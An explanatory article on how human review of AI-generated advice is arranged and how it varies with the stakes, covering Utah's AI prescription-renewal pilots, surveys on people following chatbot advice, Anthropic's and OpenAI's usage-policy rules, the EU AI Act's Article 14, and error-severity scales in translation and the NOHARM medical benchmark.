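# How human review of AI-generated advice varies with the stakes

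## What reviewing AI advice before use means

Human review of AI-generated advice means having a person check what an AI system has written before someone acts on it. Translators were already correcting machine translations for clients decades before ChatGPT existed. People now also ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots, about illness, savings and marriages, where a wrong answer can do far more damage than a clumsy sentence in a hotel brochure. Translation remains a useful comparison because most of its errors do little harm, though a mistake in a drug leaflet can do as much harm as any bad advice.

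### One question, three routes

A woman has taken an antidepressant for two years. She feels well and wants to know whether she can stop.

On the direct route, which is the simplest, she types the question into a chatbot, reads the reply and acts on it. On the edited route, she writes to her clinic. Software there drafts an answer with an AI model, and a clinician checks the draft against her medical record, corrects it and sends it. On the automatic route, she writes to an online health company whose system sends AI replies within seconds. Some days later, a clinician at the company reads a sample of them. If the reply she received was wrong and is in the sample, the company can write to her again, but by then she may have been off the tablets for a week.

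All three replies could be word for word the same. The difference lies in who could have stopped a bad one.

Review before use means that a person checks a particular AI output, with the power to change or stop it, before anyone relies on it. On the edited route, the clinician does this if she actually reads the draft. On the automatic route, the patient already has the reply by the time the clinician reads it, so even a careful reading is not review before use. On the direct route, the woman who asked is the only person who can check the answer.

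The clinic and the online company are both producers, because each uses AI to make an output and passes it on to someone else. The woman is the recipient, the person who may act on it. The direct route has no producer in this sense, since the chatbot's maker supplies the tool and the woman uses it for herself. If she forwards the answer to a sister on the same drug, she becomes a producer. A qualified reviewer has the training to judge the output in its field and, where the law requires it, the licence. Leaving the review to recipients is a problem because most of them are not qualified, and the woman is asking because she does not know the answer. She does know some things that no clinician knows, such as how many doses she skipped last month, and she can notice when a reply gets her circumstances wrong, but she is much less able to notice errors in the pharmacology.

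### What can go wrong, and how badly

Suppose the reply tells her that she can stop taking her antidepressant tonight. Many antidepressants cause withdrawal symptoms when people stop them suddenly, so doctors usually lower the dose in steps. Advice to stop at once is an error of commission, a recommendation that is wrong or harmful. Now suppose the reply says only, and correctly, that many people come off antidepressants after a long spell of feeling well. Leaving out the need to lower the dose in steps is an error of omission, a failure to include something the recipient needed. A lone recipient will usually find the omission harder to catch, because nothing on the screen looks wrong and she would have to know already what should be there.

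Stakes are the harm that an error could do, including how large the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it and how many people it would reach. They depend on the situation, so people can judge them before knowing whether the reply contains an error. Severity is the grade that someone gives to an actual error based on its consequences. The two can differ. A misspelt drug name in the woman's reply, for example, is probably a trivial error in a high-stakes message. The stakes also depend on the route, since a fault in the automatic system can reach every patient who asks the same thing before anyone reads the sample.

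A British poll shows why counting errors is not enough. For Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), the pollster Opinium asked 2,000 UK adults about AI chatbots in July 2026. Of the 837 who had turned to AI for advice, 23% said it had given them wrong advice that caused a real problem. Among those, 30% named embarrassment or upset, 25% a financial loss, 24% a health scare and 21% a damaged relationship. The 23% figure would therefore count an awkward evening the same as a lost deposit. Respondents also judged for themselves whether the advice was wrong and whether it caused the problem, and Uswitch, a price-comparison site, has an interest in a striking headline.

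Tailored advice is harder to check than general information. A reviewer can compare a general statement, such as "Doctors usually lower the dose in steps", with a textbook. Tailored advice is a recommendation fitted to one person's circumstances, such as a schedule based on a woman's current dose and history, so the reviewer needs to know her history too. Chatbots increasingly tailor what they write. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested two ways of tailoring in a five-day trial with 992 people who discussed relationships with a language model. One version of the model used summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the other used a profile that the researchers had generated from a long questionnaire. Repeated use explained more of the change in how people saw the AI than personalisation did, but participants with a personalised model differed in how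 they sought advice and what they disclosed.

### Testing, review and monitoring

Companies check their AI systems in ways other than review before use, and the different checks are easy to confuse. A pilot in Utah used all of them in sequence, on a question close to the woman's: whether a patient should keep taking a drug. The health technology company Doctronic built an AI system that renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) mentions depression among the conditions they treat.

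The system was tested before launch. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a spokesperson for the state's commerce department said the system's recommendations had matched human doctors' in more than 99% of cases in the company's data. Such a figure helps a regulator decide whether to allow a pilot, but a patient cannot use it to determine whether her case is one of the exceptions.

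Review before use means that somebody looks at a patient's case before the AI's advice takes effect. This happens in the first phase of Utah's pilot with Doctronic, where a licensed physician reviews each refill that the system recommends before it reaches a pharmacist, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the second phase, the system may send refills straight to the pharmacist, and the company checks a 10% sample of the system's decisions. The third phase relies on random sampling. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic must also send the state a monthly report with complaints, excerpts from a random sample of cases and the rate at which physicians agreed with the system. Sampling and reporting are forms of monitoring. They can reveal a pattern of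 mistakes and protect later patients, but they come too late for a patient whose refill has already gone out. A pharmacist may still refer any refill to a physician, though the pharmacist probably has less of the patient's history than the reviewing physician had.

The early results show why a test score is a poor substitute for reviewing cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, all within the first phase, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, well below the 99% in the test. The gap does not clearly show that the system did worse with real patients. When the first physician did not approve a renewal, he or she had asked for more information, and a second physician mostly thought the request unnecessary. In 97% of cases, at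 least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The sample is also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Still, nobody could have predicted the 91% from the test score, or known from it which patients needed a second look.

How long close checking lasts depends on how a program is designed. The Utah Office of AI Policy has set thresholds for Legion Health, which runs a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs. A physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the rate of agreement with the system must exceed 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 cases afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, random samples are reviewed monthly. The same product can therefore move from the edited route to the automatic one within a year, and a patient might not notice the change.

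### When the recipient is the only reviewer

Most AI advice is given outside any arrangement like Utah's, because people ask a chatbot directly. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. They found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason, including 22% who use them to get information about treatments and 15% who use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

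In a poll from February and March 2026, the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 58% of adults who had used AI for advice on their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for advice on their mental health. That leaves many people whose own judgement was the only check, although plenty of their questions will not have needed a doctor. A later appointment is also not the same as a review of the AI's reply, because the patient may already have acted on it or may never mention it.

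The best recent figure for financial advice comes from a Gallup poll of 5,075 adults in spring 2026. About one in five of those who had sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI, according to *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026). The share of all adults must be lower than that headline states, because the figure covers only people who sought advice. Fewer people use AI for emotional advice, about one in ten US adults in a February survey by the Pew Research Center (2026).

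People can ask an AI for advice without acting on it, and someone who reads a reply sceptically and ignores it has reviewed it. The largest study of what people do after receiving such advice is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents, who each chose health, careers or relationships as their subject. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of eight versions of the chatbot, which differed in how strongly the instructions stressed safety, whether the chatbot was to give actionable or general advice, and whether it had the participant's personal details. A ninth group talked about hobbies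 and interests instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and reported what they had done.

Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The hobby group's rate shows how readily people report following almost any suggestion, so the gap of 16 percentage points is perhaps more informative than either rate alone. Access to personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. Neither the safety instructions nor the push for actionable advice made a reliable difference.

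Luettgau and colleagues then looked at stakes, in nearly the sense defined above. They used language models to grade the advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how reversible it was, and how much time it would take to carry out, and they combined the grades into one measure. A careful reviewer should accept less advice as that measure rises. The researchers found no reliable difference in how often participants followed low-stakes and high-stakes advice, and even at the top of the scale participants reported following it more than 60% of the time. Their best estimate was that people followed advice slightly less at higher stakes, so participants may have been somewhat more cautious in a way the study was not sensitive enough to detect. The evidence is also correlational. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not assign people to receive risky advice, and those who received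 it may differ from the rest in other ways.

The participants were not measurably better off afterwards. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. They do not seem to have been harmed either, but they had a safeguard that ordinary users may lack. A classifier, a small language model trained on the judgements of clinicians, coaches and counsellors, screened every message and had the chatbot rewrite any that looked harmful. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. That rate is low for everyday problems, but it is little guide to the risk in a question like the woman's, where the danger lies in technical detail. The screening was also done by software, so no person reviewed the messages before the participants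 read them.

The 75.6% also needs careful interpretation because it is based on self-reports. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants chose how to split a possible real £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, a chat with another person, or no advice. They rated the AI as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet average donations did not differ significantly (£25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none). People can admire advice and still do roughly what they already intended, and this may be true of some of Luettgau's participants who reported following advice. The comparison is limited because splitting a prize is a matter of preference, while the woman with the antidepressant is missing a fact and has much less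 of her own to fall back on.

So it is uncertain how well recipients review AI advice, and nothing in these results suggests that they become much stricter when more is at risk. Officials at Utah's AI office, by contrast, say they want more evidence before they allow a trial when a wrong answer would be worse or harder to undo. Producers could follow the same principle when they decide which outputs a person checks, how closely, and with what training. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between translated leaflets and advice about pensions or marriages.

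## Which AI advice a person must review

Producers usually start from existing rules when deciding which AI outputs a person checks. The companies that make the models set conditions in their usage policies, which customers accept when they use the service, and the European Union has a general law on AI. Together, these rules use four tests: the field an output belongs to, whether it is tailored to one person, whether someone may rely on it, and whether the result favours that person. The tests are indirect measures of stakes that a producer can apply before anyone knows whether an output contains an error.

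### Four tests in Anthropic's policy

The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" every "High-risk AI Recommendation" before a producer delivers it as advice to an individual who might rely on it, or uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation. An online clinic would break this rule if it sent high-risk recommendations at once and had a clinician read a sample of them later. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

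To be high-risk, a recommendation must first fall in one of eleven areas. The legal, medical and financial areas are mainly about advice. The other eight are mainly about decisions on people's lives: credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status or the outcome of civil disputes. The medical area, which covers mental health conditions too, includes diagnosis, recommending a treatment, and starting, stopping or changing a drug or its dose. It also includes reading one person's symptoms or test results to judge how urgently they need care, advise them on side effects or plan their treatment. The financial area is narrower and covers personalised recommendations to buy, sell or hold particular investment products or divide money among them, advice on a person's own taxes, and tax returns that the producer prepares for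 someone to sign or file.

Within those areas, Anthropic requires review only when the output concerns a particular person. A producer may explain how a treatment or investing works without a reviewer, as long as it does not apply the explanation to the individual's circumstances. Wellness content on sleep, stress, nutrition or exercise is also exempt. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) exempted wellness "advice", while the current text exempts "content" and gives education as the example. A leaflet on healthy eating is clearly exempt under both versions. A personal diet for someone with kidney disease looks more like a treatment plan, so the wellness exemption may not cover it.

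The reliance test sets a low bar, because it is enough that the individual *might* rely on the advice. Its main effect is to exempt internal work from separate review, such as drafts, research and summaries that are not the recommendation the producer finally delivers. For example, when software drafts a reply for a clinician, someone must check the draft before it is sent, but not before it reaches her inbox.

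Where the law allows it, a favourable result lets a producer skip the review in just four situations: when the producer pays an insurance claim, approves coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, grants eligibility for a healthcare service, or grants or continues a public benefit. The decision must be wholly favourable, so a reduced payment still needs a reviewer. This is presumably because a wrong refusal hurts the patient, while a wrong payment mostly costs the insurer. That is broadly right, although an agency may later demand back a benefit that it granted by mistake. Anthropic sensibly left loans off the list, since approving a loan that the borrower cannot repay harms the borrower. It also left off advice, which may be very dangerous even when it is welcome, such as when a medical chatbot tells someone that they are fine and don't need to see a doctor.

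The qualified person needs training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one for that activity, and remains responsible for what the producer delivers. The producer must also tell the recipient clearly that it used AI, even after a person has reviewed the output, though it need not name Claude. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explains that a California law on clinical messages, by contrast, drops the disclaimer once a licensed professional has read and approved the message. Anthropic does not require the producer to name the reviewer or describe the review, so a patient learns that AI was used for the reply but not whether her own doctor read it.

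### How Anthropic's rule grew

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) initially required professional review only of legal, medical or financial advice that businesses gave consumers, and it banned businesses from automating decisions about credit, jobs and housing. In 2024 Anthropic moved those decisions into a longer list of high-risk uses, which it allowed only if a qualified professional reviewed them. That list also included journalism, which Anthropic has since removed.

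Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. "Consumer-facing" was an awkward fit for hiring, where the employer sees the AI's ranking but the applicant never does. The 2025 clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, did mention decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers", so the two texts differed slightly. The 2026 policy applies if an individual might rely on the advice or is the subject of the decision, regardless of who sees the output. This is a better test, because a ranking can harm an applicant who never reads it.

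Anthropic also changed who may do the review. In 2025 it required a "qualified professional in that field", and it now accepts a qualified person with training *or* experience. An experienced recruiter without a formal credential can therefore review a shortlist. In medicine the change probably makes little difference, since licensing law will usually decide who may do the job.

### OpenAI's separate rules for advice and action

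Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, customers may not use its services for "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". They also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials. A separate clause forbids automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. These actions include decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. Medicine, law, credit, insurance, housing and employment are among the areas named, but the list is introduced with "such as", so it is not exhaustive, unlike Anthropic's.

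The clause on advice requires a licensed professional, but "appropriate involvement" need not mean reading every reply. A doctor who designed the questions in a symptom app but never saw an answer might count as involved. The clause on actions requires human review but does not specify the reviewer's qualifications, so a manager with no medical training could approve an automated treatment decision and satisfy the wording, though perhaps not the law. Anthropic asks for both a qualified person and a check on the particular output.

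An earlier, shorter version of OpenAI's clause on advice, in effect from 29 October 2025, prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. The wording left unclear who was providing the advice, and many people concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, denied this on 3 November. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*, he wrote that this was not a new change to the terms and that "Model behavior remains unchanged."

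The 2026 wording removes most of that confusion because it binds people who build or offer tools for others, and a woman who asks ChatGPT about her own medicine does neither. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) says the revision clarifies, among other things, the company's requirements for high-stakes uses. But the new wording may also release someone the old wording covered. A self-employed health coach might ask ChatGPT whether a client should stop a drug, then email the answer under his own name. He would be providing tailored medical advice but arguably not offering an AI tool. If he used Claude, Anthropic's policy would require a qualified person to review the answer before he sent it.

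Tying the rule to licences also makes its scope depend on local law, and US states differ over what counts as practising law. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes past disputes over the boundary. In 1967 a court convicted a non-lawyer over a best-selling book on estate planning, though the conviction did not survive a First Amendment challenge. In 2014 South Carolina's Supreme Court found that LegalZoom, a website that fills in legal forms from customers' answers, was not practising law. A chatbot that drafts a will after an hour's conversation is somewhere between a form and a lawyer, and two states could classify it differently. Anthropic avoids this problem by listing the preparation of legal documents for someone to sign, whether or not it requires a licence.

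### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act sets oversight requirements for whole systems rather than for single pieces of advice. Its Article 14, on human oversight, applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people in charge of oversight be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, a requirement that, as written, comes closer to matching review to stakes than either company's policy does.

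Article 14 does not, however, require anyone to check each output before use, except when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In that case, which does not involve advice, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though this does not always apply to police and border authorities. For the other systems Article 14 covers, someone must be able to override the output. A hospital with triage software could perhaps comply by giving a trained nurse the means to change the order of patients, even if she accepts most of the rankings without examining them.

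*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's part on automation bias focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes. It also argues that a duty to enable awareness of the bias is difficult to enforce. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but it doesn't control how many patients a hospital requires a nurse to process in an hour.

Article 14 covers little everyday advice. One route into the high-risk class is the list of uses in the Act's Annex III. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* summarises the annex's entries on essential services: eligibility for public benefits and healthcare, creditworthiness, risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls and emergency patients. The annex does not include recommending a fund or advising someone on a marriage. The other route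 is through product safety law. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that some medical devices containing AI are high-risk and must meet the Act's requirements in addition to the existing rules for devices.

Classification also depends on the purpose the provider specifies, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. A general chatbot that answers a question about heart medicine will therefore usually not be classed as high-risk, while software sold for managing heart patients' treatment may be, even if both use the same model and give the same answer.

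None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management.

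### Five cases

Suppose an app built on a commercial model sends customers five replies that nobody has checked. One explains how statins lower cholesterol. Another tells a customer whether to stop taking her statin. A third tells a customer whether to sell a fund he names, a fourth tells a customer whether to leave her partner, and a fifth translates a restaurant menu. Customers might rely on all five, and none grants a claim or a benefit, so whether a person must review each reply depends on its field and on whether it is tailored to the customer.

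| Reply | Field on Anthropic's list | Tailored | Anthropic: qualified review first? | OpenAI: licensed professional involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How statins work | Medical | No | No | No |
| Whether to stop her statin | Medical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether to sell a named fund | Finance | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the advice needs a licence |
| Whether to leave her partner | None | Yes | No | No, unless it amounts to licensed therapy |
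| Translation of a menu | None | No | No | No |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act would apply at most to the reply about stopping the statin, and only if the app's maker intended the app as medical software of a kind the Act classes as high-risk.

The two statin replies are more alike than they appear in the table. "Statins can cause muscle pain" is general information, while "Your muscle pain probably comes from the statin" interprets one person's symptoms and needs a reviewer. But a customer with sore legs who reads the general sentence will draw the personal conclusion herself, and she may stop the tablets just as quickly. The tailoring test doesn't account for this because it is based only on what the producer wrote.

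The tests work well in the fund case. Finance is on the list of fields, and the advice names a specific product and concerns one man's money, so a person clearly must review it, even without the separate conduct rules that govern financial firms. A general explanation of how funds spread risk would go out unreviewed, but he could check that elsewhere.

Advice about whether to leave the partner needs no reviewer under either policy, because relationships are not a listed field and people need no licence to give an opinion on them. Yet leaving may change where the woman lives, how much money she has and how often she sees her children, and she may not be able to undo it. The conversation can also turn unexpectedly to advice that does need review. If the app tells her that her exhaustion is depression and that separating would treat it, it has diagnosed a mental health condition and recommended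 a treatment, which Anthropic lists and which some US states restrict under laws on AI therapy. If it tells her that she is entitled to half the house, it has given legal advice. A producer that takes the policy seriously would need a way to catch such statements as they appear, even though it advertises only help with relationships.

Most menu translations are low-stakes because a diner who gets lamb instead of beef is unlikely to be harmed, but a translation that leaves out nuts could endanger someone with an allergy. Translation also fits oddly with the rest of Anthropic's policy, which exempts helping someone understand advice that a qualified person has already given. A translated letter from a cardiologist arguably qualifies for that exemption, so a wrong dose in the translation could reach the patient without review. However, a US rule on medical translation requires a qualified translator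 to check some machine output.

### What a list of fields misses

With a list of the advice a person must review, a developer can see before writing any code that dosing advice is included, and can budget for clinicians. The list also limits self-deception by leaving less to the producer's judgement. A producer that had to estimate the stakes of every message would have a financial reason to estimate low.

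The tests for which advice needs human review fit the stakes poorly for both minor and serious advice. Moving a hay fever tablet from morning to evening adjusts a treatment, so it appears to need the same review as a change in chemotherapy. Anthropic does not define "meaningfully", and its policy does not require a deeper check as the possible harm grows. Meanwhile, an app might advise a customer to lend his life savings to his brother. This tailored financial advice could ruin him, but it names no investment product and does not concern tax, so it appears to fall outside the current definition of finance. The 2024 version covered anything "related to financial decisions". The tests also ignore how many people an output reaches. A general article on statins that omits a serious warning could mislead a million readers, yet the rules would not require anyone to review it before publication.

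Enforcement rests largely with the companies. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use of the models and can warn a customer, restrict its access or cut it off. The team can see much of what passes through Claude, but the clinician reviews the draft afterwards in the clinic's own software, where Anthropic would not normally see whether she read it or just clicked "send". Neither company's policy requires a producer to record its reviews or report on them, whereas Doctronic must report to Utah every month. In a help page for developers, *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude*, Anthropic describes its safety features as "not failsafe" and calls its partners "a second line of defense".

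Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications, according to its list of past policy changes. The next month, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register and relied on monitoring for violations instead. Utah has planned much the same move from prior review to monitoring for prescriptions.

Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government in 2025 saw the clause on licensed advice mainly as legal protection for OpenAI. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen said that OpenAI meant to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user, and Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel doubted that this would be enough in court. Such a clause can also help the people who receive the advice, but a company that mainly wants a legal defence has less reason to check whether users obey it.

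### The case for letting people ask directly

None of these rules requires review when a person asks an AI for advice directly. Anthropic's rules do not explicitly exempt someone who asks Claude about her own health, but their duties fall on whoever provides a recommendation to an individual, and it would be strange to read them as requiring her to have a doctor review the answer before she sees it. The woman with the antidepressant can therefore ask a chatbot her question and get an answer that a clinic using the same model could not send her unreviewed without breaching its contract.

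There are good reasons to accept this apparent inconsistency. Many people who ask a chatbot a legal question have no lawyer. Roberts expected people who represent themselves in court to keep using ChatGPT regardless of its terms. He thought the 2025 wording would mostly hurt them, partly because OpenAI could accuse a user who sued it of breaking the rules. The narrower 2026 wording should ease that worry.

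Delay can also do harm. A man who describes crushing chest pain at three in the morning should not have to wait for a reviewer to approve "call an ambulance now," even though it is tailored medical advice. Limiting chatbots to general information would not be much safer, because people would still apply it to their own cases, without help. The low rate of harmful messages in the UK AI Security Institute's trial suggests that most personal advice from chatbots is not dangerous.

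Open access to AI advice gives someone who cannot afford a lawyer or a doctor an answer she would not otherwise have had. But she is also less likely to have a professional catch a mistake in it, and less able to absorb the loss if nobody does. For most questions, access is probably worth that risk. This is much less clear when wrong answers are rare but ruinous, because a person with no savings and no doctor has no way to recover from one.

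## How the severity of an error is measured

Translators grade the severity of an error mostly by the damage to the text, while doctors grade it by the harm to the patient, so the same mistake can rank very differently on their scales.

### Penalty points in translation

Many translation companies and researchers use a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, which dates from 2014. The evaluator, usually a professional translator, compares a translation with the original and marks each error. She gives it a type, such as mistranslation, omission or style, and then one of four grades. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, define the grades and give the usual penalty for each:

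- Neutral (0 points): a change that the evaluator would merely prefer, or a fault that is not the translator's.
- Minor (1 point): an error with a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is for its purpose.
- Major (5 points): an error that seriously affects any of these, or that appears in a prominent place.
- Critical (25 points): an error that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or that creates a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

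The evaluator adds up the penalty points. Suppose a hotel's 1,000-word guide for guests has three clumsy phrases and one line that wrongly calls a dessert safe for people with nut allergies. The clumsy phrases are minor errors, at 1 point each, and the line about nuts is a critical error, at 25 points, so the guide gets 28 penalty points. To compare texts of different lengths, the evaluator divides the points by the number of words and subtracts the result from 100%, which gives the guide a score of 97.2%.

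Whether that is good enough depends on the buyer. In an example from Lommel and colleagues, a buyer of legal translation accepts up to 5 points per thousand words, while a buyer of user-written technical help accepts up to 28. The hotel guide would fail the first standard and just pass the second, even with the dangerous line about nuts. A text with 28 clumsy phrases and nothing dangerous would get the same score.

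Adding up points can rank a safer text below a more dangerous one. In a worked table from TTT's *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), part of an online tutorial for evaluators, a text gets 30 points without any critical errors. Ten minor errors add 10 points, and two major errors add 20 because the project manager has doubled the weight of that error type. On points alone, this text is worse than the one that could put a guest in hospital. Many evaluation systems avoid this result by failing any text that has a critical error, whatever its total.

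### Why the weights differ

The European Parliament, which buys translations from outside contractors, uses much larger multipliers. Its *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) sets them at 50 for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one. The Parliament divides the total by characters rather than words, which offsets some of the difference in size. A critical error counts 30 times as much as a minor one, compared with 25 times under the usual MQM weights, and a major error counts three times as much, compared with five.

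Machine translation researchers often choose differently again. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of errors in human reference translations, reserves a 25-point penalty for output that is not a translation at all and scores critical errors as major ones, at 5 points each. The hotel guide would then receive no larger a penalty for the line about nuts than for a badly garbled sentence about the swimming pool.

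| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical | Points for the hotel guide | Minor errors that equal one critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual MQM weights | 1 | 5 | 25 | 28 | 25 |
| European Parliament | 50 | 150 | 1,500 | 1,650 | 30 |
| *REBEAL* | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Some researchers drop the critical grade. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of AI translations of memes, uses only major and minor because its researchers found no meaningful difference between critical and major errors in such material. That is reasonable for memes, but in a hospital it would remove the most important distinction on the scale.

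None of these weights is based on measured harm. Lommel and colleagues ask only that the penalties rise steeply from one grade to the next. They describe an organisation that tried several sets of weights until the scores matched its evaluators' sense of which translations were acceptable. This is a sensible way to set a purchasing standard, but it does not show that a critical error is 25 times as bad as a minor one.

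The grades also depend on the situation. According to TTT's *Preliminary Stage*, an error that is critical in one project may be minor or even neutral in another. Transius, a research centre at the University of Geneva, makes the same point about punctuation, which usually matters little but can change the meaning of a sensitive passage. A misplaced comma in a hotel's address is a minor flaw, but one in a dose written as "2,5 milligrams" could cause an overdose.

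Evaluators given the same instructions still disagree about where an error begins, its type and its severity. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of language rather than to poor training. The disagreements matter less over a long text, and the researchers recommend more than 200 sentences for a stable score. An MQM score can therefore help a clinic decide whether to keep using a translation system, but it is a poor guide to whether one short letter is safe to send. Someone has to read the letter to judge that, and a translator can correct any errors without scoring them.

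### Damage to a text, harm to a person

*MQM Terminology*, a working list from the web standards body W3C, defines severity by an error's effect on the usability of the text. It defines accuracy as how well the translation reflects the meaning of the original. If a leaflet gives the wrong dose, a translator who renders it faithfully has made no accuracy error, although a patient who follows the translation may be poisoned. But a mistranslated title can ruin a museum brochure without hurting anyone.

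The two kinds of severity overlap in MQM's critical grade, which covers a risk of serious physical or financial harm. But the grade also covers damage to a company's reputation and useless texts, so readers cannot tell from a count of critical errors how many could injure someone. The Parliament's definition of a critical error mentions only that the content is unfit for use.

Medical scales rate an error by what could happen to the patient if someone followed the advice, or failed to do something the advice left out. Researchers have also used these scales to rate machine-translated hospital discharge instructions.

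### How NOHARM grades medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), which measures how often AI recommendations could hurt a patient and how badly. The current version, from 2026, also includes a trial with physicians.

The researchers began with 4,356 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details so nobody could identify the patients. For each case, specialists selected ten variants with changes that should not affect the advice, such as the addition of an irrelevant past illness. The original cases and their variants made 1,100 tasks.

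Next, the researchers needed a list of what a good answer should include and what it should avoid. Eight language models proposed possible actions for each case, both good and bad, and the researchers condensed these into 4,249 distinct options, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option without seeing one another's ratings. They used a scale from 1 to 9:

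- From 7 to 9, the doctor should take the action, and leaving it out is an error of omission.
- From 1 to 3, the doctor should not take the action, and recommending it is an error of commission.
- From 4 to 6, the benefit is uncertain, and the option gets no harm grade.

An error's severity depends on how far the score is from the middle of the scale. Errors are mild at 3 or 7, moderate at 2 or 8, and severe at 1 or 9. Errors of inclusion and omission are therefore rated on the same scale. For the woman who wants to stop her antidepressant, "stop tonight" might score 2 and "lower the dose in steps" might score 8. A reply that included the first or left out the second would contain a moderate error.

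Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise lowered it by one grade. The physicians' ratings of appropriate and inappropriate options fell within three adjacent points of the scale 95.5% of the time. They agreed much more than evaluators usually do on single sentences in a translation, but they rated actions from a prepared list and did not have to find the errors first.

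One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. She wants to continue, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 gave a strong answer, advising her doctor to hold the dose, bring in her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a weaker one, advising a slower infusion with drugs to prevent a reaction and close monitoring. The weaker answer is organised and sounds careful, so a hurried reader could easily accept it.

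A language model compared each AI answer with the list, and its grading agreed with physicians' about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. The share of cases containing an error with the potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four AI tools made for clinicians. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. All the systems also did worse when irrelevant details of a case changed.

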